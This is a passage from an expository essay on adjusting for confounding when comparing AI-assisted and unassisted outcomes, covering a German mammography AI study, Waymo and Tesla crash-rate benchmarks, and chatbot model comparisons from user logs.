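In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, sometimes with a third as supervisor. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her. The AI system, Vara MG, is viewing software from the Berlin company Vara with two AI functions. The first, normal triaging, puts a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist on examinations that the model classifies as highly unsuspicious (57% of the total). The second, the safety net, covers the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads such an examination unaided. If they judge it unsuspicious, the software shows an alert, marks the suspicious region and prompts them to reconsider.

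An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist submitted the report from the AI viewer. This put 260,739 examinations in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the viewer, so the study mostly measures the effect of giving AI support to one of the two readers.

During data collection, feedback sessions with radiologists revealed that some were reading the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, which had a separate tab for them, and then switching to other software for the rest. They could do this because the worklist showed the tags before they chose a viewer. They switched because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all the readers had made their annotations in the same software, and because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the AI group included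 a disproportionate share of women who were unlikely to have cancer. The original analysis plan did not account for this, so Eisemann and colleagues changed it.

### The "normal" tag as a prognostic measure

The software computed the tag for every examination, including those in the control group, before any radiologist read the images. The tag is therefore a baseline covariate, even though it comes from the system under study. It also predicts the outcome very well. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 normal-tagged examinations and 1,177 in the 93,915 others, or 0.23 and 12.5 per 1,000. These two rates form a simple prognostic score, the chance that radiologists working without the AI would detect a cancer.

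The tag also predicts the treatment, since 59.4% of the AI group had it, compared with 53.3% of the control group. At the control group's rates, the AI group's mix of examinations would have yielded 0.594 × 0.23 + 0.406 × 12.5 = 5.2 cancers per 1,000. The control group's own rate was 6.0, so the prognostic gap is about −0.75 per 1,000. Subtracting this gap from the raw difference in detection of +0.46 gives +1.2, so the raw comparison left out more than half of the apparent benefit.

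The six-point imbalance in the tag affects the expected detection rate nearly twenty times as much as the five-point imbalance in breast density, although the two would look similar in an ordinary balance table. Dense breasts were more common in the AI group, at 36.4% against 31.4%. But the study's adjusted detection rates without AI were 6.2 per 1,000 for dense breasts and 5.4 for the others, so the imbalance in density would add only about 0.04 detected cancers per 1,000 to the AI group's rate.

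### Why the tag and the readers

Eisemann and colleagues chose what to adjust for by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Its main hidden variable is whether the woman has cancer. Cancer affects what radiologists find and, through the tag, which viewer they choose. If cancer affects that choice only through the tag, comparing examinations with the same tag removes the confounding, even though the tag is an imperfect guide to who has cancer.

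The other confounder is the reader set, meaning the two or three radiologists who read the examination. Radiologists differ in their attitude to AI and in their skill, and those who like the AI viewer may also recall more women. Of the 547 reader sets, some rarely used the AI viewer and others nearly always did. The AI group contained 387 of the sets and the control group 485, so 325 must have been in both. The other 222 were in only one group, so they provide no comparison between reading with the AI and without it.

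### Overlap weighting

Eisemann and colleagues estimated the propensity score, e, with a logistic regression of AI use on the tag and the reader set. A common next step is inverse-probability weighting, which gives each treated unit a weight of 1/e and each control a weight of 1/(1 − e), so that both groups represent the whole population. This works badly when scores are close to 0 or 1. If a reader set used the AI for 99 of 100 examinations, the one remaining examination would get a weight of 100, so a cancer found in it would count as 100 cancers.

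PRAIM instead used overlap weighting, a method that Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, developed. Treated units get a weight of 1 − e and controls a weight of e, so each unit counts in proportion to its chance of having been in the other group. Suppose one reader set used the AI for 90 of 100 examinations and another for 50 of 100. The total weights are then:

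- First set: 90 × 0.1 = 9 for the AI examinations and 10 × 0.9 = 9 for the controls
- Second set: 50 × 0.5 = 25 for each

Each set now has the same weight in both groups, and the second set has nearly three times the weight of the first. In general, the weight of a kind of examination is proportional to e(1 − e), which is highest when e is 0.5 and falls to zero when all examinations of that kind were in the same group.

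Li and colleagues proved that, among weights that balance the covariates, these weights give the smallest variance in large samples if the outcome is equally variable in both groups. If the propensity model is logistic, the weights also make the weighted mean of every covariate in the model exactly equal in the two groups. The usual remedy for extreme scores is trimming, which discards units with scores outside chosen limits, but the results can depend on those limits.

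The disadvantage of overlap weighting is that the estimate applies only to examinations that could plausibly have been read either with or without the AI system, not to all women screened. Li and colleagues consider this population interesting in its own right because both treatments are in real use there. In PRAIM, however, it consists largely of examinations by radiologists who switched between viewers, and these radiologists had the most opportunity to select cases.

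In *Simulation-based selection of a propensity-score weighting approach*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2024) compared four methods before choosing overlap weighting. They simulated five levels of the tag's influence on the choice of viewer, with 1,000 data sets for each. Unadjusted regression and ordinary inverse-probability weighting were clearly biased. Inverse weighting with trimming was nearly unbiased but less precise. Overlap weighting had no relevant bias and at least 79.7% power to show that the AI was not inferior. The simulations varied only the tag's influence, so they do not show how overlap weighting would perform if radiologists' choices also depended on something unrecorded.

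### What the adjustment changed

The table compares the raw results with two adjusted versions. The middle column adjusts for the tag alone, using the calculation above, and the last column gives the published result. Each cell gives the AI group's rate, the control group's rate and the difference before rounding.

| Per 1,000 women | Raw | Adjusted for the tag alone | Overlap weighting on tag and reader set |
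|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 v 6.0 (+0.5) | 6.4 v 5.2 (+1.2) | 6.7 v 5.7 (+1.0) |
| Recalls | 44.5 v 38.4 (+6.1) | 44.5 v 34.8 (+9.7) | 37.4 v 38.3 (−1.0) |

The published increase in detection is 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). It is larger than the raw increase of about 8% because of the tag.

After adjustment, the recall rate went from 16% higher with the AI to 2.5% lower (interval −6.5 to 1.7%). The change of sign must come from the reader sets, because adjusting for the tag alone makes the difference larger. Radiologists in the AI group recalled more women both among normal-tagged examinations (12.3 against 10.8 per 1,000) and among the rest (92 against 70).

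Weighting barely changed the control group's recall rate but cut the AI group's from 44.5 to 37.4. Overlap weighting gives little weight to AI examinations read by sets of radiologists who used the AI viewer nearly all the time, so the drop suggests that these sets recalled unusually many women. They may have been cautious readers, or the AI may have increased their recalls, but they read too few examinations without it for anyone to tell. The finding that recalls did not rise therefore applies mainly to radiologists who used both kinds of viewer.

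### The study's defences

Eisemann and colleagues concluded from many further analyses that their findings were unbiased and robust. Adding age, screening round, breast density and the presence of a supervisor to the propensity model left the increase in detection at 17.6%. This offers limited reassurance, at least for density, because adjusting for density could hardly have changed the estimate. Adjusting for each radiologist separately instead of for the reader set gave an increase of 19.0%.

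Inverse-probability weighting with various trimming limits gave similar results, and so did stratification, which compares examinations that have the same tag and the same reader set. Stratification is a useful check because only some radiologists chose their viewer by the tag. A logistic model in which the tag has the same influence on everyone would balance the tag and the reader sets separately, but might not balance their combinations. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the choice of weights, but they all use the same recorded variables, so none can detect a confounder missing from the data.

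The placebo analysis was meant to address that problem. Eisemann and colleagues replaced the AI with a placebo intervention, kept the model's other assumptions and estimated the effect again. The estimate should have been close to zero and was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9 to 11.6%. They interpreted this as "indicating no residual confounding", but the interval is too wide for that conclusion. It includes a bias of 11%, which would account for more than half of the reported increase in detection. A placebo also has to resemble the real choice of viewer. If an analyst generates the placebo groups from the tag and the reader set, the groups will be unrelated to anything that radiologists noticed but did not record, so the test cannot reveal confounding from those observations.

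The tag is also coarse, because examinations without it range from slightly unclear to highly suspicious. The safety-net model scored both groups, so its scores can divide these examinations further. The score was high enough for an alert in 3.7% of the AI group's untagged examinations and 3.3% of the control group's, so the AI group may have had somewhat more cancers to find among them. In the extreme case, if every cancer found in the control group's untagged examinations had a score that high, the tag-adjusted difference would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 per 1,000. Adjusting for the reader set may remove some of this imbalance, but the reported propensity models do not include the safety-net result.

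### Choosing a viewer after a first look

An examination's group depended on which viewer the radiologist used to submit the report. A radiologist could open an examination in one viewer, notice something and finish in the other. Eisemann and colleagues describe switching in response to the tag, not the images, but the reasons they give (the zoom and the consensus conference) apply to any suspicious examination. Switching in response to the images would move cancers into the control group and make the AI look less useful than it is. An unsure radiologist might also turn to the AI viewer for a second opinion, which would have the opposite effect.

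Because cancer is rare, even a little switching could greatly affect the comparison. Radiologists found 2,836 cancers in untagged examinations. If about 160 of these were in the AI group only because a radiologist had switched to the AI viewer after a first look, switching would account for the whole difference in detection between the two groups' untagged examinations.

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the normal-tagged examinations, compared with the 36 expected at the control group's rate. They may have moved suspicious-looking cases to the other software, or the tag may have made them less attentive. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

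Switching also means that the control group may have had some help from the AI. A radiologist who changed software because an examination lacked the "normal" tag already knew that the AI had not cleared it. If this made them more careful, the study would understate the AI's effect.

The best evidence that the benefit is real comes from the AI group alone. Radiologists in that group changed their assessment after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of these cases turned out to be cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them, but the AI very likely accounts for at least some of the increase.

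Vara had an interest in the result. It funded the study, and three of the authors were employees with stock options, as Eisemann and colleagues disclosed with their simulation. The data came from Vara's quality-assurance database, according to the notes to the public dataset, also titled *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But the dataset and the analysis code are open, so outsiders can refit the models and add the safety-net result or the date of screening.

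### Comparison with a randomised trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists could not choose which examinations to read with AI. A computer randomly assigned the examinations of 105,934 women after imaging, and before each session the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

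MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each examination. Its software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and only one read the rest. The number of readings fell by 44%. MASAI therefore measured the combined effect of adding AI and removing many second readings, whereas in PRAIM every examination still had two readers.

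Radiologists in MASAI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (interval 9 to 51%). PRAIM's adjusted increase of 17.6% is inside that interval, and its raw increase of about 8% is just outside. This gives some support to the adjustment, but the two studies used different software and workflows in different countries, so the true effects may differ.

MASAI gives less support to PRAIM's result on recalls. Recalls in the trial were 8% higher with AI, with an interval from −1% to 17%. That interval includes PRAIM's raw increase of 16% and, narrowly, no change, so the trial can't show whether PRAIM's adjustment was right to turn the increase into a decrease.

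Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some of them would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, the clearest increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may not progress. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance.

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. PRAIM has not yet reported this number, but Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it for MASAI in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's criterion that AI-supported screening should be no more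 than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

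## Crash rates of automated and human-driven cars

A driverless taxi company decides which districts and roads to serve, which almost entirely determines which miles its software can drive. Nobody chooses between a human driver and software for each mile, as the radiologists in PRAIM chose a viewer for each examination. The audit therefore has to focus mainly on the outcome, using how often human drivers crash in the places where the automated cars drove.

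*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared the driverless taxis of the US company Waymo with human drivers. In four urban areas between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles with no driver, and people drove 222 billion. If the unit is a mile and the treatment is automated driving, the average propensity score is about 1 in 4,400. On freeways it was zero, because the driverless cars did not use them. The prognostic score is much easier to estimate, because data on about 900,000 police-reported human crashes are available.

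### A benchmark built from human crash rates

Suppose an analyst divides the roads into cells, such as small squares on a map or types of road. The human crash rate in a cell is the prognostic score of every mile in it, meaning the number of crashes to expect if a person had driven that mile. Averaging these rates over the miles that the automated cars drove gives the location-matched benchmark:

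Benchmark = Σ (share of automated miles in cell c) × (human crash rate in cell c)

Epidemiologists call this calculation standardisation. An invented example shows how much it can matter.

| Road | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of automated miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 4 | 40% | 90% |
| Highway | 1 | 60% | 10% |

People average 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 crashes per million miles, but they would average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 if they drove where the automated fleet drove. The fleet's rate of 2.6 is therefore 30% lower than people's would be in the same places, even though it is 18% higher than their overall average. The difference between the two human averages, 1.5, is the prognostic gap that the audit of model versions subtracts from a raw difference.

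The answer applies to the roads the fleet used. Calculating it requires human crash data for those roads, and there is plenty of that data, but it doesn't require automated driving elsewhere. The answer doesn't show how the fleet would do if it drove 60% of its miles on highways.

### Waymo's official comparison

Waymo publishes a comparison of this kind and updates it regularly. The latest version, announced on September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June.

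| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (−85 to −79%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (−85 to −77%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (−99 to −85%) |

The intervals here are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 183, 80 and 3) and treat the human benchmark as exact. Chance error in the benchmark is negligible, but systematic error may not be.

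The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo then reweights it to match where its own cars drive. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Averaging the five published area benchmarks for injury crashes, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each, gives 3.77. San Francisco dominates that average because it supplied 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

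A comparison with the IIHS study suggests that matching within cities raised Waymo's benchmark substantially in San Francisco but changed it little in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and did not correct for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark using an estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, its benchmark would be about 1.3 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the IIHS figures, but about 4.6 in San Francisco, compared with 1.3 in the IIHS study. The likely reason for the difference in San Francisco is that the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense city.

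Waymo's injury result can therefore be recalculated with less favourable benchmarks:

| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | −82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | −74% |
| IIHS area for San Francisco, with the correction | 2.30 | −71% |
| IIHS area for San Francisco, no correction | 1.57 | −57% |

The last row understates Waymo's advantage, because people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported and the city is riskier than its surroundings. Every benchmark shows a reduction, though its size varies a good deal.

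Finer matching can also introduce errors. The IIHS study's overall human rate is 4.06 crashes of all severities per million miles. Weighting its city rates by Waymo's mileage lowers this to 3.84, and weighting by both city and year raises it to 4.12. The rise comes largely from Phoenix, where the human rate went from 4.56 in 2023 to 5.55 in 2024. The number of crashes there hardly changed, but the recorded mileage fell by almost a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

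### What counts as a crash

In the IIHS data, the result depends far more on which crashes are counted than on the weighting by city. Until June 2025, a federal order required companies to report almost any contact involving an automated vehicle, even a scraped undercarriage. By contrast, more than half of all human drivers' crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

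Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the companies' crash narratives to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable. Counting these 64 crashes gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (interval 60 to 75%). Counting only the 25 reportable crashes would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate, while counting all 372 would put it 83% above.

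These judgements are subjective, but the federal records allow a rough check because some of them include police involvement. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the records for 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, which would put Waymo's rate 59% below the human rate.

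Adjusting for background variables cannot fix this kind of mismatch, because the problem is in how the outcome is measured. The choice of unit can also cause a mismatch. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the US has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's own record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet with an average crash rate look over 70% worse than human drivers.

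In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias that may also be a real benefit to the public. A taxi can travel empty only because it has no driver, so occupancy is a post-treatment variable and the comparison should not adjust for it. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

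### The choice of human driver

Even a perfectly matched benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to this standard in its headline. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average driver doesn't make a fleet "safe", and they consider it equally legitimate to compare the fleet with how well people could drive. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to estimate because nobody has good figures for the miles they drive.

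The age of the car is easier to take into account. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. These percentages imply that drivers of recent models had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so newer cars account for little of Waymo's advantage.

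The types of crash give some further support. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, while other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern fits a gain from better driving, which should be larger for the crashes a driver can most easily prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

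### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. US senators asked for proof of the company's claim that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Tesla also presented its safety statistics to European regulators, which helped it win approval in the Netherlands. The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found several invalid comparisons behind the claims. One compared Teslas with the average American vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features than a new Tesla.

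The insurance figures above suggest that the age of the car explains only a small part of a tenfold difference. Road type could explain more. At the crash rates in the invented example, a system that had no effect on safety, but 90% of whose miles were on highways, would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, 41% below the human average of 2.2.

This problem also arose with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system before FSD. Goodall examined it by normalising Autopilot's crash risk for road type and driver age, and returned to the company's figures in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). Age matters because owners share the driving with the system, and those who use it a lot may differ in age, and so in crash risk, from those who don't.

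Correcting for road and age would not account for the driver's choice of when to use the system. A Tesla owner can switch it on when the road is clear and take over when the road looks difficult. The assignment then depends on something the analyst doesn't see, as it did with the radiologists who could change viewers after a first look. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel to take over, so their record includes the difficult moments.

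The outside evidence against Tesla's claims is also weak. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, the highest monthly number so far. But a count can rise because people use the system more. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. It also notes that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the invented rates, that change in roads alone would raise the expected crash rate by 9%.

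The change in roads can't be the main reason for the increase, though, because crashes rose sharply both on and off the highway. By Motorhead's count, crashes with a deployed airbag in the first nine months of 2026 were up from a year earlier by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads. More use, worse performance or fuller reporting could each have contributed. The available evidence doesn't establish Tesla's claim that FSD is ten times safer or its critics' claim that it is more dangerous than a person driving alone.

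### What matching by cell leaves out

A cell's human crash rate is an average over everything that varies within it. Suppose people in one cell drive 80% of their miles by day, when they have 3 crashes per million miles, and 20% at night, when they have 8. The cell's rate is then 4. If an automated fleet drives 40% of its miles in that cell at night, people on the same schedule would have had 5 crashes per million miles, so the benchmark of 4 is too low and understates the fleet's advantage.

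Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are higher late at night and that its benchmark does not adjust for this, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's taxis may drive more at night, but this can't be confirmed without mileage by hour. Part of the night-time risk comes from drunk and tired drivers. A benchmark should include that part if the comparison is with people as they drive now, but not if it is with a competent driver at the same hour.

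Speed could bias the comparison in the other direction. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes on slow roads tend to be milder, whoever is driving. If Waymo's cars used more of these roads than human drivers in the same cell did, the benchmark would be too high for serious crashes. Waymo publishes human crash counts and mileage for each cell, so outsiders can test other weightings, but they can't add a variable that the mileage data lack.

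### A succession of versions

A crash rate for "automated cars" also averages over different systems. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, while Cruise, which has since closed its driverless service, had a rate well above it. Most other operators can't be compared this way because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

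Within Waymo, the treatment changes with every software release. The company pools all its driverless miles because, it says, dividing them would leave too few crashes for precise estimates. Waymo drove more than a third of the 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the pooled result gives more weight to recent releases but doesn't describe any single release.

Pooling releases could hide a bad one. Suppose one release drove 5 million miles and caused injury crashes at twice the usual rate. It would have about 7 such crashes instead of the expected 3 or 4, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance, and Waymo's overall reduction would still round to 82%. A doubled rate of serious-injury crashes would be even harder to detect, because a typical release of that size would have none.

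The yearly figures also don't show whether the software is improving. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on 16 crashes, so the fall could be due to chance, and the mix of cities changed too. To compare two releases fairly, an analyst would need the older release's crash rate in each cell as the prognostic score. If the company updates the whole fleet at once, the date alone determines which release drove a given mile, so the two releases don't overlap in time. Any change in traffic, weather or reporting rules that coincides with an update would then look like an effect of the software.

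## Chat logs in which users choose the model

Companies often offer several chatbot models at the same time, and they log which one each user chose and how that user rated its answers. These logs can hold millions of conversations, but average ratings are hard to compare across models because the traits that lead someone to choose a model can also affect how they rate it.

### Why average ratings mislead

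Suppose 80% of users like short summaries and 20% like detailed ones. Model A writes short summaries and model B writes detailed ones. Users are satisfied with 80% of the summaries in the style they like and 40% of the others, and everyone picks the model that writes in the style they like. Both models have a satisfaction rate of 80% in the log. If the company assigned models at random, A would satisfy 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of users and B would satisfy 48%.

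With A as the reference, the audit's formula splits the raw difference of zero into two parts. The people who chose B are 40 points more satisfied with it than they would be with A, and the prognostic gap is −40 points. Averaged over all users, however, B is 24 points worse than A. If a company moved everyone to B because the ratings were equal, satisfaction would fall from 80% to 48%. Recording each user's taste would not be enough to predict this fall, because nobody who likes short summaries used B, so there is no overlap.

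Users match models to tasks. For the Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) studied a week of conversations with its Claude models. On paid accounts, people used Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage normally paid for a task.

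The task also appears to affect success, as judged by Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Comparing conversations about the same narrow task reduced the difference to about 3 points, so some of it came from differences in the tasks the two groups brought. The task therefore probably confounds comparisons of Opus with other models. Experience would too if long-standing users choose Opus more often.

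People also decide which tasks to give an AI system. In an earlier report in the series, Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeded half the time on Claude.ai tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. On a fixed set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, the same model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. Users can break up a long task and correct mistakes along the way, which explains some of the difference, but they also bring tasks they expect to work.

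### Queries sent by a router

Sometimes a router chooses the model instead of the user. Suppose a large model answers 70% of hard queries and 95% of easy ones correctly, while a small model answers 50% and 90% correctly. If 80% of the queries routed to the large model are hard, compared with 20% of those routed to the small one, the log will show the large model answering 75% of its queries correctly and the small one 82%, even though the large model is better at both kinds.

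A router's choices should be easier to adjust for than a person's, because they depend only on the information it receives. If the company logs all that information, ignorability holds. But if the router always sends the same kind of query to the same model, there is no overlap. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for the adjustment.

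Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, trained routers on such logs with the doubly robust estimator. This combines a prediction of the outcome with a propensity score. For model t and prompt x, the estimated outcome is

Ŷₜ(x) = r̂ₜ(x) + 1[t answered] × (y − r̂ₜ(x)) / p̂ₜ(x)

Here r̂ₜ(x) is the predicted outcome, y is the logged outcome and p̂ₜ(x) is the estimated chance that the router would choose t. The indicator 1[t answered] is 1 if t answered this prompt and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with the prediction and corrects it wherever the log contains a real result for t. Dividing by p̂ₜ(x) applies inverse-probability weighting to the prediction errors.

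Suppose a model answered 25 of 100 similar prompts. The analyst predicted a 70% success rate, but the model succeeded on 80% of the 25, so the prediction errors add up to 2.5. Dividing by the propensity score of 0.25 gives 10, or 0.1 for each of the 100 prompts, which raises the estimate from 0.7 to the correct 0.8. If the prediction had been right and the propensity score wrong, the errors would have averaged zero, so the wrong score would not have biased the estimate. Like matching on both scores, the estimator is consistent if either the propensity model or the prediction model is right, provided that ignorability and overlap hold.

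Tsiourvas and colleagues tested their routers on a dataset of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. They kept one answer per prompt to imitate a log. With cost ignored, a router trained without correcting for selection scored 66.9, routers trained with various corrections scored 83.3 to 85.0, and one trained on all the answers scored 86.0. The doubly robust estimator accounted for little of this gain, since a method that only predicted each model's outcome scored 83.3 and a similar one using the estimator scored 83.5.

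The simulated log also violated the method's assumption of ignorability. A model's chance of selection rose with its accuracy on the prompt, so the assignment depended directly on the outcome. Ignorability would hold only if the recorded features of a prompt fully predicted each model's accuracy. The corrections still worked well, but a real log might violate the assumption in a more harmful way.

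### Combining an experiment with replay

Chat logs rarely record a user's taste or mood, so adjusting for recorded variables cannot remove their influence. *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford, addresses this by separating what each model would have written from how users would have scored it.

The causal graph has five variables: the context X (the prompt and any other stored input), the user's unobserved state U, the model A, its output M and the score Y. The user's state influences both the choice of model and the score, which makes comparisons of models' scores in the logs misleading. The graph has no arrow from U to M, so the user's state does not affect the output once the context and model are fixed. It also has no arrow from A to Y, so the model affects the score only through its output.

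The method uses three sources of data:

- A large log of conversations in which users chose the model
- A small experiment that assigns models at random and collects users' scores
- Replay, which means running a stored prompt again through another model to obtain the output it would have given

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and replay are enough to identify each model's value:

1. In the experiment, the user's state has no influence on which model they get. It also has no influence on what that model writes for a given context. The people who see a particular output are therefore a fair sample of the people with that context, and their average score is free of self-selection. Call this average r(x, m) for context x and output m.
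2. A person would score the same output in the same way outside the experiment, so r(x, m) also applies there.
3. Replay shows which outputs model a would produce in context x. Averaging r(x, m) over those outputs gives the model's value in that context.
4. Averaging over contexts gives its overall value.

In the summary example, a random sample of users would be satisfied with 72% of short summaries and 48% of detailed ones. If replay showed that A writes a short summary only 90% of the time, A's value would be 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 48 = 69.6%. The log would overstate both satisfaction rates because each style went to the people who like it.

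If the experiment were large enough, the company could average each model's scores instead of using replay, but such experiments disrupt people's work and so tend to be small. With 20 models and 20 scores, each model gets about one. Replay lets a score for one model's output inform the estimates for other models that write something similar. The logs can make these estimates more precise, for example by showing which features of an answer tend to go with high scores, but a larger log does not remove the bias.

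Chatbots also provide some randomness without an experiment, because they can answer the same prompt in different ways. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes logging an answer that the user could have received but did not, along with its probability relative to the answer shown. This can identify the effect of a feature such as a friendly tone, even when unrecorded traits influence both the answers and the user's reaction. The method compares answers from one system, so it can't replace random assignment of the model.

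### Where the assumptions fail

The proof needs all of the following assumptions. The second column gives an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch back to a favourite model |
| Replay matches live output, and the experiment covers the same kinds of output | The log lacks a document or tool result that the model received |
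| A person scores the same output alike in every setting | People are kinder to a model they chose themselves |
| The user's state affects the output only through the context and choice of model | The user reacts to the first answer and so changes the second |
| The experiment has the same mix of contexts as the population of interest | Volunteers ask different questions from other users |
| The model affects the score only through its output | Users see the model's name or wait longer for its answer |

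The fourth assumption is the most restrictive because, as Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge, it limits the proof to single exchanges. In a single exchange, the model receives only the stored input, so two users who send the same prompt can expect the same kind of answer. In a longer conversation, a patient user might ask for a correction and an impatient one might change the subject, so the user's state affects what the model writes next.

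Adding the whole conversation so far to the context does not solve this problem. The user wrote the later messages in response to the model's earlier answers, so they are post-treatment variables. If a model's clear first answer saves the user from asking a second question, a comparison of second answers leaves out that benefit.

### Tests on stored outputs

Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways of using the three sources on real model outputs, with synthetic assignment of users to models. For the first benchmark, they took 48 difficult news articles and stored one summary of each article from each of 20 summarisation systems. A language model rated every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They then invented four types of user who weighted these qualities differently, and used a formula to set which system each type tended to choose.

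They measured success by regret, which is the value of the best system for an article minus the value of the system the method recommends, averaged over articles. If the best summary is worth 0.80 and the recommended one 0.77, the regret for that article is 0.03. They used six strengths of confounding, two log sizes, two experiment sizes and two reward formulas, which made 48 settings. The table shows average regret under the simpler reward formula.

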